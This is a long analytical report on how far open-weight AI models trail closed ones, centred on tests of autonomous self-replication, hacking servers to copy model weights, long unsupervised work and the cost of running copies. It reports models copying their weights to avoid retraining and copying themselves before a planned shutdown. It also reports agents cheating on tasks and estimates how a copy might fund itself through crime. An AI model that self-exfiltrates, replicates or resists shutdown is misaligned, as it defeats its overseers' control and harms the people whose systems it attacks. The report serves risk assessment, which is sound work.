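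Sometimes a new model is more capable but needs the same hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro's files are as large as K3's, but it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 44 for K3, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 67%, up from 13%. An operator who had already set up a server for K3 could get this improvement by downloading the new files.

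## Tests of self-replication and long unsupervised work

A person who rents or buys a server can run an open-weight model on it and can also switch it off. To keep running against everyone's wishes, a model would have to find computing power and either pay for it or break in, install and start a copy of itself, stop people from shutting that copy down, and work for weeks without making a mistake it could not recover from. Researchers have tested some of these abilities in open-weight models but have hardly tested others.

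### What a model would need

METR published an analysis of this scenario, which it calls rogue replication, in November 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group Palisade, summarises it as a threat from agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI introduced in 2025, divides replication into four parts: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, getting a copy to run on it, and persisting there.

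An open-weight model can obtain its own weights much more easily than a closed model, because it can download them from a public website, whereas a closed model would have to steal them from a company that guards them. In some of Air and colleagues' experiments, the agent downloaded its weights this way without anyone suggesting it.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's 2026 study of whether AI models could start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies. A model there would already be close to its weights and to a lot of computing power, so the study complements the 2024 analysis rather than revising it.

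Companies now give self-replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays releases.

### The first replication tests

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, December 2024) reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves. The researchers told each model to replicate itself on the machine it was running on, and counted a trial as a success if a second, independent copy was running at the end. Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in nine out of ten trials and Llama 3.1 70B in five. Neither model ever refused. Some failures were basic. In one, the model shut down its own server because of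 a suspected conflict with the new one.

The set-up made copying easy. The model started in a folder that contained its own files, on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs and room for two copies. It didn't have to find a computer, pay for one or break into one, so the trials mostly tested whether a model could install and start software.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) partly answered this in a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They tested whether 32 models, nearly all open-weight, could copy themselves to a target device that lacked some of the necessary software. Eleven succeeded at least once, including one with only 14 billion parameters. The success rate rose from 10% at that size to 70% at 123 billion parameters. But the agents still had legitimate access to the target, which Air and colleagues consider the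 main limitation of this work.

All eleven models were weaker than the best closed models of the time, so ordinary open-weight models could copy files to a machine that accepted them by early 2025. We can infer little from this about whether a model could survive on its own.

### RepliBench

RepliBench covers more of the problem, including passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI reports results on 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

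The models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They were weaker at getting a copy to run on new machines and at keeping access to those machines. Pan and colleagues found that much weaker models could copy themselves, which seems to contradict this result, but they had given those models a machine that was more or less ready to use.

A model can score well on separate tasks and still be unlikely to finish the whole sequence. If replication took four stages and a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI also simplified the tasks, and in 2025 it considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection.

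Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Air and colleagues cite a result from the original RepliBench study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Under this rule, a 7% chance of success per attempt is enough to score above 50%. The measure is reasonable when a model can retry freely, but a bank may not allow nine more attempts after rejecting a forged identity document.

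AISI also tested open-weight models on RepliBench, but it reports how far they trail closed models only on general benchmarks and time horizons. Their lag in the ability to obtain money and computing power by ordinary means is therefore unknown.

### Breaking in and copying in a single run

Air and colleagues removed the assumption of legitimate access. Their agents had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to take over the server behind it, copy a model and its agent software there, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments. These are the results on the first target, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

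| Model | Weights | Took over the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 97% | 81% |

GPT-5.4, from March 2026, also reached 33%, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded. The closed models could not copy their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B's instead.

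On these easy targets, copying was harder than hacking. Opus 4.5 took over the server every time but rarely got a copy running. Open-weight models that failed late in a run had usually filled their context window or hit a time limit on the file transfer. The team had not tried to optimise its agent software for any particular open-weight model, and better software could probably fix many of these failures.

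Opus 4.6 was the first closed model in the test to succeed at least a third of the time, and Qwen3.6-27B had also reached that rate by the time the study came out on 7 May 2026, so the lag was three months at most. This understates the closed models' lead, because Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time and no open-weight model in the study came close. The estimate is also rough, because the two kinds of model used different agent software and, with 48 runs, the true rate for Qwen3.6-27B could be anywhere from about 22% to 47%.

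The researchers then tested whether the copies could copy themselves. They rented a server in Canada and three target servers in the United States, Finland and India, and put a different security flaw on each target. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the Canadian server. Without further help, it spread to all three targets in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy attacking the next server. This was a single demonstration. In repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

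Low rates like these would not necessarily stop a population of copies from growing. On average,

new copies per copy = attempts before someone removes it × chance of success per attempt

and the population grows if the result is greater than one. At a 33% success rate, four attempts are enough. At 6%, it takes 17. A successful replication took between 30 and 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, ten days would allow 240 attempts and, at 6%, about 14 new copies.

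The weakest part of that calculation is its assumption of an endless supply of suitable targets. Each test target had one simple flaw, no defensive software and login details stored where the agent could find them. The researchers also told the agent where the target was. A real replicator would have to find servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with large enough GPUs. Air and colleagues consider this the likely bottleneck and did not test it. Owners of expensive GPUs may also notice within ten days that someone else is using them.

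### Replication on cheap devices

If a model could run on ordinary household electronics, it would have many more targets. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), an Anthropic study published in October, tested this possibility. A model with nine billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes two of the experiments. The researchers connected 15 Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them at 0.39 tokens per second. In a separate, isolated test with eight simulated Android devices, GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials. The researchers treat this result as an upper bound because the simulated devices had an access port with no password.

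Zhou and Freeman found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete a simplified replication from start to finish, but GLM-5.2 is far too large to run on a TV box. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, so no model that fit on the devices could spread reliably. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

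Air and colleagues' results make that forecast more believable, since their best open-weight model had only 27 billion parameters. But it ran on a data-centre GPU, and speed is a serious problem on cheaper hardware. At 0.39 tokens per second, the 15 boxes would write about 34,000 tokens a day, not much more than GPT-6 Astra generated for one average task on the Intelligence Index. Zhou and Freeman accept that such a replicator might be slow, taking days to double in number. They worry more that there would be no central point at which to shut it off.

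### How METR computes a time horizon

Persisting also requires long stretches of competent work. The usual measure is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it using more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long. For the remaining tasks, it uses estimates or times from its own checks.

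The model then makes six attempts at each task. METR checks for cheating and fits the same S-shaped curve that Lyptus used for hacking. It reports the usual 50% horizon and also an 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 80% success.

The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can do, not how long it can run unattended. Models usually finish tasks within their ability several times faster than people do. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, and models do worse on messier work. A copy would have to do a lot of messy work to keep itself running, some of it involving people who want to stop it.

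A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a system that has to keep itself running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 54 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes. Extending the same curve implies 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more very short tasks, so this last figure is only illustrative.

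### The lag in time horizons

METR evaluated six DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025 and found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about level with the closed frontier of late 2024. It also published the models' time horizons and release dates, which readers can use to calculate each model's lag. Kimi K2 Thinking was released on 6 November 2025 (Willison 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*), and later that month METR measured its time horizon at just under an hour.

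| Open-weight model | Released | 50% horizon in minutes | First closed model at that level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 5 | GPT-4 (5) | 18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 18 | o1-preview (22) | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 27 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version (29) | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (update) | May 2025 | 31 | o1 (39) | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Just under 60 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (54), or o3 (92) and o4-mini (78) | 8.4 or 6.7 |

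Kimi K2 Thinking has two lags because its horizon was so close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The lag runs from February 2025 if the two models count as equal, or from April, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, if a closed model must have strictly matched Kimi's score. The margin was even smaller for DeepSeek V3, whose horizon was about 15 seconds longer than that of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without those 15 seconds, its lag would have been 6.2 months instead of 3.4.

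The measurements are nowhere near that precise. METR's interval for the R1 update runs from 13 to 64 minutes. Still, it is fairly clear that the lag fell to about three months around the release of R1 and had grown to seven or eight months by late 2025. The threshold study found the same pattern, but it used METR's data as one of its benchmarks, so its result is not independent of METR's.

AISI also compared open and closed models on METR's tests and found a lag of at most eight months, twice the four months it found on the Intelligence Index. It suggests that tuning to well-known benchmarks or trouble with long tasks could explain the difference. Mozilla compared fitted trends instead of individual models and found a shorter lag of 4.4 months.

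GPT-5, released three months before Kimi K2 Thinking, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, more than twice that of Kimi K2 Thinking. Air and colleagues cite METR's estimate that horizons double roughly every four months. At that rate, a lag of seven to eight months means the best closed models can handle tasks three to four times as long as the best open-weight models can.

#### No comparable figures for 2026

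METR's log of measurements, which runs to May 2026, contains no open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking. After testing that model, METR (2026) changed its tests, increasing the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and re-estimated 14 models. According to a forum post by louismegatron, none of the models on the new version was Chinese. The time horizons of Kimi K2 Thinking and the newest closed models therefore come from different sets of tests.

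Even the new tests soon became too easy. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Horizons of 20 and 60 hours might look much the same, so the gap between the best open and closed models would be hard to measure even if METR tested both. For 2026, the closest substitute is Lyptus' finding that GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind, but that applies only to hacking tasks.

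The forum post also argues that the lag matters less than it seems, because Chinese models are cheap enough to run twice. If attempts were independent, a second would raise a 50% success rate to 75%. But METR's data suggest that attempts are far from independent. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, a second attempt would raise its overall rate from 50% to only 58%, and further attempts could never raise it above 67%. Retrying also requires knowing which attempt worked, and a copy that has lost its only server cannot try again.

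### AI research

A population of copies would not improve just by spreading. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that copying a weight file produces an exact duplicate, so natural selection has no variation to act on. To become more capable, an open-weight replicator could download a newer model when someone published one, or try to do AI research.

There is little evidence on the second option. METR's June 2025 tests included RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but METR combined the results with those from other software tasks and gave no separate lag for research. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, is probably the closest substitute, and open-weight models were very far behind on it.

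Hintze's own experiment tests a small part of the skill by asking models to write a program that trains a tiny language model to reproduce that same program. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Writing a short training program is much simpler than improving a modern language model, and Hintze concludes that it is not yet feasible for a large model to replicate by training its successor.

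For the more creative parts of research, there may be no lag to measure yet. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR in November 2026, gives an update on public models' abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The article also mentions another METR study, which suggests that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. An open-weight model of equal ability would not speed up research as much for a small operator or on a group of stolen servers, because Anthropic has far more computing power for experiments.

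### Which abilities have a measured lag

Putting these results together with the hacking tests gives a very incomplete picture:

| Ability | Measured lag of open-weight models | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | About four to seven months in 2026 | No active defenders |
| Copying and starting itself after a break-in | Three months at most in May 2026 | Very easy targets, and closed models then did far better |
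| Long unsupervised work | About seven to eight months in late 2025 | Short, tidy tasks, and no newer general measurement |
| Buying computing and passing identity checks | None | Published results do not give a lag |
| Earning money | None | Obtaining money tested only in simplified tasks |
| Avoiding shutdown and keeping access | None | Tested only in simplified tasks |
| AI research | None | No separate score for open-weight models |

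Most of the abilities for which no lag has been measured involve other people. A program can check whether a copy of the model is running, but a realistic test of earning money needs customers or victims, and a realistic test of avoiding shutdown needs someone trying hard to shut the model down. Whether a copy could earn enough to pay for its own hardware also depends partly on prices.

To replicate itself, a model needs all of these abilities except AI research, so the last one to arrive determines when it can. If the untested abilities lag no more than the tested ones, an open-weight model could have the full set within a year of the first closed model that does. But no test has shown that even a closed model has the full set.

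### Ability and inclination

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told the model to replicate. The results therefore show what models can do when asked, but give very little evidence of what they would do otherwise.

AISI reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication. Other researchers have produced attempts by creating a motive. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus had learned from training documents that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Pan and colleagues' 2025 study also describes open-weight systems that copied themselves before a planned shutdown, which they had discovered while working on an unrelated task.

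A model could behave this way without caring about survival, because developers train models to finish tasks, and more computing power or time can help with almost any task. The 80,000 Hours discussion of METR's 2026 report suggests that this training could also motivate a rogue deployment, and notes that agents often cheated on METR's hardest tasks. In the June 2025 tests, METR confirmed cheating attempts by the R1 update in 15 of 1,048 runs, compared with two for the original R1. Cheating and escaping both involve ignoring a restriction to reach a goal, though cheating is much less serious.

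A model's own inclination to replicate matters little when an operator who wants it to replicate can ask it to. Refusals are a weak obstacle, since further training can remove them. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time on Air and colleagues' first target, but Qwen3.6-35B never refused in 31 runs.

A model's inclination to replicate itself matters much more when a careless operator asks for something harmless. Testing can't easily rule out rare behaviour. If a model makes no attempt in *n* runs, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After a thousand runs without an attempt, the rate could still be about one in 330. If people ran the model as an agent 10,000 times a day, it could make up to 30 attempts a day, although most would probably fail.

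## Estimating when small operators can afford a capability

A capability comes within a small operator's reach once someone has published weights that have it and the operator can pay to run them. The lag estimates help to date the first event and the price records the second. Together they give

date of affordability = *T* + *L* + *W*

where *T* is the date a closed model first has the ability, *L* is the lag and *W* is any further wait for costs to fall. Suppose that running the new open-weight model costs *C* a month, the operator can spend *B*, and costs fall by a factor of *r* each year. After *w* years, the cost is *C* / *r*^*w*. It equals the budget when

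*W* = log(*C*/*B*) / log(*r*)

If *C* is already below *B*, there is no wait.

For example, a job might cost $200,000 a month when the open-weight model comes out, while an operator has $20,000 a month to spend. The operator would have to wait one year if costs fall tenfold a year, or about 2.1 years if they fall threefold a year. Tenfold is the top of the general range for yearly price declines, and threefold is roughly the portion of the decline due to better algorithms.

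Because the wait depends on the logarithm of cost, errors in the cost estimate change it fairly little. If the job really cost $400,000 a month, the wait would grow by less than four months at the faster rate and less than eight at the slower one. However, *C* has to be the cost on the day the open-weight model appears. Using the closed model's launch price would ignore any fall in cost during the lag and give a date that is too late.

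Loss of control requires several abilities, so the relevant date is when the last of them arrives. Estimates for earning money and avoiding shutdown do not yet have a *T* to start from, but the data on hacking is much better.

### When an open-weight model could solve Zero Energy

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the earliest model AISI has reported as solving Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. AISI's estimates of the hacking lag run from four months (its shortest in 2026) to ten months (its longest in 2025). Counting from September, an open-weight model would solve Zero Energy between January and July 2027.

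The operator has to wait for that model even though OpenAI sells Astra to the public. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version refuses to write exploits, even as a demonstration, and classifiers check agents' reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised.

Cost would hardly delay a single attack. Even if an open-weight model were slower or less efficient than GPT-6.2 Astra and cost a hundred times its $168 per run, a run would still fit within one month's budget. Renting the eight-GPU server that Kimi K3 needs for as long as either Astra model took would cost $1,200 to $3,200. *W* is therefore zero for a single attack, and the date depends entirely on the lag.

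The budget covers only two copies running around the clock for a month. Dividing the two Astra models' median costs by their median times gives $10 to $11 an hour for each, and at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, one copy costs about $8,000 a month. The $200,000 in the example above would pay for 25 copies.

| Use | Cost per month at release | Earliest date: 4-month lag, costs fall tenfold a year | Latest date: 10-month lag, costs fall threefold a year |
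|---|---|---|---|
| One attack | $168 | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| 2 copies all month | $16,000 | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| 25 copies all month | $199,000 | January 2028 | August 2029 |
| 250 copies all month | $2.0 million | January 2029 | September 2031 |

Uncertainty about how fast costs fall shifts the estimated date when a small operator can afford to run 250 copies by more than two years, while uncertainty about the lag shifts it by six months. Studying costs is therefore more useful for someone worried about a large population of agents, and studying the lag is more useful for someone worried about one criminal breaking into one company.

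The table assumes that the open-weight model will cost as much per hour as GPT-6.2 Astra. This is only a guess, though the assumed cost is close to the $8 per agent-hour of running nine agents on a rented Kimi K3 server. The dates also assume that costs keep falling steadily. In June, *The Epoch Brief* reported an estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. If that continues, higher server rents could cancel some of the savings from better models, and the slower rate would be the safer assumption.

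*T* is also hard to predict for abilities that no closed model has yet. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer. An error in *T* moves every later date by the same amount.

### When a copy could pay for itself

The operator's budget stops mattering once a copy can pay its own way. This requires that

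earnings per hour > running cost per hour

where earnings are an average over all the copy's time, after failures, fees and stolen or frozen money.

The running cost per copy depends on how many copies share the hardware. A copy working alone would have to cover the full rent, which is $75 an hour for the Kimi K3 server and $18 for one that holds GLM-5.3. Growth is therefore easiest for an existing group of copies.

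Small differences around the break-even point matter a lot. Suppose a copy costs $11 an hour to run and earns $15. It saves about $2,900 a month, so after 2.7 months it can pay for a second copy's first month. If every copy did the same, there would be about 20 after a year. If the first copy earned $10 an hour instead, it would run out of money.

There is little evidence about what an agent could earn by itself, but demand for AI work is large. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. Agents are also getting better at office work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, at about 40 minutes per task. If an agent working at that pace cost $11 an hour to run, it would need to earn an average of just over $7 per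 attempted task, which many businesses would pay for useful work.

But Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who know whom they are paying and can complain if the work is bad. A copy with no owner would have to find customers, pass identity checks and receive money without anyone freezing its account. Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, another work benchmark OpenAI reports, though that was more than twice GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Neither benchmark requires the model to find a customer.

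Competition would make it hard for a copy of an open-weight model to fund itself through legal work. Anyone could download the same weights and offer the same work, so its price should fall towards the cost of running the model. The copy would then barely cover its costs, and would lose money if its rivals had cheaper hardware. Cheaper computing would not help, because it would lower the rivals' prices too. To fund itself, the copy would probably need some advantage that legal businesses lack, such as the proceeds of crime.

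At $168 per attack, a copy that committed crimes would just cover its costs if it made $17,000 from one attack in a hundred. Whether real attacks would pay that well is unknown, since breaking into a network is only one step towards getting money out of a victim. A copy running on hacked servers would cover its costs without any income, because it pays nothing for computing. Its growth would depend on finding suitable servers and keeping them.

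### Past lags and the time still to wait

Most lag estimates are backward-looking, but the formula requires the time from a closed model's release to the release of the first open-weight model that matches it. scaling01's backward-looking estimate put Kimi K3 about five months behind on the ECI. In July 2026, scaling01 also estimated the forward-looking lag by extending the trend for Chinese models to Claude Mythos Preview's score, which scaling01 put at about 161. On that trend, Chinese models would reach the score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave lags of 8.6 and 8.8 months.

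Kimi K3.1 Pro may already have beaten those forecasts. It scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which has an ECI of 160, on the index that Raschka used. If it also scores higher on the ECI, an open-weight model came very close to Mythos Preview's general level, or passed it, within seven months. That gap is shorter than the trend lines implied but longer than the backward-looking lag.

GPT-6 Astra's lead in hacking may take longer to close because the jump was so large. On the public ExploitBench bugs, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI then built a second version from bugs reported between June and August 2026, which the models were much less likely to have seen in training. Astra scored 39% on these and Sol scored 5.5%. Stricter scoring may explain some of the wider gap, but the results suggest that the public version understates Astra's lead. GLM-5.3 was well behind Sol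 even on the public version, and Sol never solved Zero Energy.

Records that cover more time also include longer lags. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* describes open models as having always been six to 18 months behind. A 14-month lag would put the first open-weight solution of Zero Energy in November 2027, and an 18-month lag in March 2028. The January date is based on a four-month lag, which is close to the best case for open-weight developers, so the range should extend further on the late side than on the early one.

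### Ten times less computing power

Lags will stay near their past length only if their causes stay roughly the same. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes computing power as the most important cause. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. More computing power allows larger training runs and more experiments, and most of the spending goes to experiments.

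A developer with a tenth of a rival's computing power could keep up by using it ten times as efficiently. It might invent better methods, copy other companies' methods, or train on their models' answers. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one.

Epoch AI doubts that new methods do. Scarcity encourages developers to look for savings, and DeepSeek has found some, but richer companies can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google also introduced most of the major advances, including reasoning models.

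Copying is more helpful, because a developer that knows a method works can avoid many failed experiments. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much computation as o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Outside language models, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. But closed companies can copy too, and published weights and papers make that easy. Even a developer that understood a new method immediately might need another three months to train a model with it.

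A simple model shows how efficiency affects the lag. Suppose ability depends on effective computing, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which a developer uses it, and that effective computing at the frontier grows by a factor of *g* a year. A developer with *k* times less is then behind by

log(*k*) / log(*g*) years

If *g* were ten, a tenfold disadvantage would mean a lag of one year. Methods that reduced the disadvantage to 2.5-fold would cut the lag to just under five months. The growth rate is invented, but the calculation shows how a developer can be far poorer than its rivals and only a few months behind. If the ratio of their spending stays the same, the lag can stay constant even as the absolute difference grows enormously.

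### How much depends on distillation

Epoch AI considers distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, to be the most promising of the three methods for poorer developers. It guesses from patchy evidence that distillation makes their computing several times more effective. Distillation does not take much data. Researchers have distilled R1 with about four billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

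Smaller models gain less from distillation. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, while a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 62.1% and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8%. Distillation can therefore help a large open-weight model catch up without putting the same ability on a phone or a TV box.

Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, is not the main reason Chinese developers keep up. The further training that produced GLM-5.3 used more varied environments, in which the model learned by trial and error. Distillation does not give a developer those environments or the software to run them at scale, but a developer can buy them. Lambert hears that American data companies are selling environments to Chinese developers, perhaps including the same ones that American AI companies use.

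Lambert gives more weight to the speed of release. Z.ai probably publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. A Chinese developer can spend that time improving its model. If Lambert is right, the measured lag depends partly on how long closed companies hold back their models, and would grow if they released them sooner.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an unnamed source. This suggests that distillation matters more than Lambert thinks, at least for a new and much larger model. However, this is one anonymous account, and flagship models run late for many reasons. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 on 23 November,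 using an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters.

GLM-5.5 has roughly three trillion parameters, so a small operator would need a server like Kimi K3's to run it, at more than $50,000 a month. If Z.ai's claim about GLM-5.4 holds up, a model with similar ability already runs on hardware that fits the budget.

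### The November 2026 chip rule

For years, Chinese developers have worked around American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply them with large amounts of computing from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' sources say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases, usually about six months, to grow to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The rule could also delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

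Less frequent releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. The lag grows until the next release, so its average is the lag at release plus half the interval between releases. Lengthening that interval from six months to twelve would add three months to the average lag and six months to the lag just before a new model comes out. The open-weight frontier would be affected less if another developer released a better open-weight model in between.

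The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes pressure from Washington and American competitors as a threat to methods Chinese companies have long relied on. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raises the possibility of a gap of up to nine months, which would be longer than most recent estimates but well within the range since 2023.

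The rule will probably have little effect on models due in the next few months, since developers did much of the work on them before it existed. It could matter more for models released in the second half of 2027, though by then developers may have regained some of the lost computing power through licences, smuggling or better Chinese chips. In an essay written before the rule, Epoch AI thought the gap in computing power was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but was much less certain about later years.

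American open-weight developers limit how far the lag can grow, because the rule does not restrict them. Amazon's Ergo was just under six months behind when it came out.

The rule may also reduce running costs outside China. The rent for one B300 fell 7% in under four weeks, to $7.19 an hour in late November, according to an index quoted by The Business Times. At the time, Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese demand. Renting eight B300s for a month at that price would cost $42,000. The rule could therefore lengthen *L* and slightly shorten *W*, although a few weeks of prices are not enough to show what caused the fall.

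### Developers who stop publishing

An open-weight model that matches a closed one appears only if a developer able to build it decides to publish it, and developers have often changed their minds. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay arguing that open models were the way forward. By early 2026, Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next model closed, and it later reportedly planned to release open versions "eventually". Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. Baidu, which had earlier committed to closed models, published an open-weight one after R1.

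A single willing developer is enough. Suppose five developers can build a dangerous model and each has a 70% chance of withholding the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.7^5 = 83%

Their decisions are not really independent, because a government could forbid publication, a serious incident could frighten all of them, or investors could demand that they charge for access. Such shared pressures matter much more than one company's restraint because they can change every decision at once. Lambert (2026) argues in Interconnects that bans would fail even so, since training a model near the frontier costs little compared with deploying one widely, and some other country would eventually do it. That argument is strongest for models somewhat behind the frontier and weaker for the first model to match a new dangerous ability. Only a few companies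 can build that first model, so a ban could still delay its release.

A lack of funding may stop developers from publishing open weights before any law does. In mid-2026, Lambert expected Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising funds, perhaps before the end of that year, and expected this to affect their models three to nine months later. The models are widely used. Fireworks, a company that hosts them, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. But the revenue from hosting goes first to the host, and a developer may get little of it. Z.ai seems to be in a better position than most, with a reported $1 billion in annual revenue, much of it from installing models on customers' own hardware.

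A developer can also release a general model with a dangerous ability reduced, as Moonshot did with exploit writing in Kimi K3.1 Pro. The formula therefore needs to use a lag measured on that specific ability and allow for the chance that someone restores the ability through further training.

### Models that closed companies keep to themselves

Closed companies can also change the lag by delaying their releases. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. That version may not have been final, but if it was close, GLM-5.3 followed the first use of this ability by about six months, rather than the 4.7 months counted from the announcement.

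When a company holds back a closed model, the measured lag shrinks because it is counted from a later date. The open-weight model does not arrive any sooner, and it may arrive later, because nobody outside the company can study the closed model or train on its answers. A short measured lag in 2027 could therefore mean that open-weight developers are catching up, or that closed companies are releasing less of what they have.

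scaling01 suspected the second explanation when Kimi K3 came out. The analysis argued that American companies were withholding their strongest models because of legal uncertainty and the models' abilities in hacking and weapons, and that they had already moved on to much larger ones. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out within about two months. Neither release proves the point, but together they fit it better than the idea that the frontier had slowed down.

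Internal models could also widen the real gap by speeding up research at the companies that have them. In April, Epoch AI described the speed-up as noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. A company with ten times as much computing can run far more AI researchers and give each one more experiments. If that makes its research faster, the lag could grow even if the ratio of computing stays the same.

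### Arguments for a shorter and a longer lag

Cloutier and colleagues make the best case for a shorter lag. In their account, each era begins when one closed company makes an important advance, and its rivals then work out what changed and reproduce it. If the catch-up time halved once more, it would fall from 4.8 months to 2.4. More data companies, more published research and more capable AI assistants could help followers learn faster. AISI's estimates of the hacking lag have also fallen since 2025, which supports this view.

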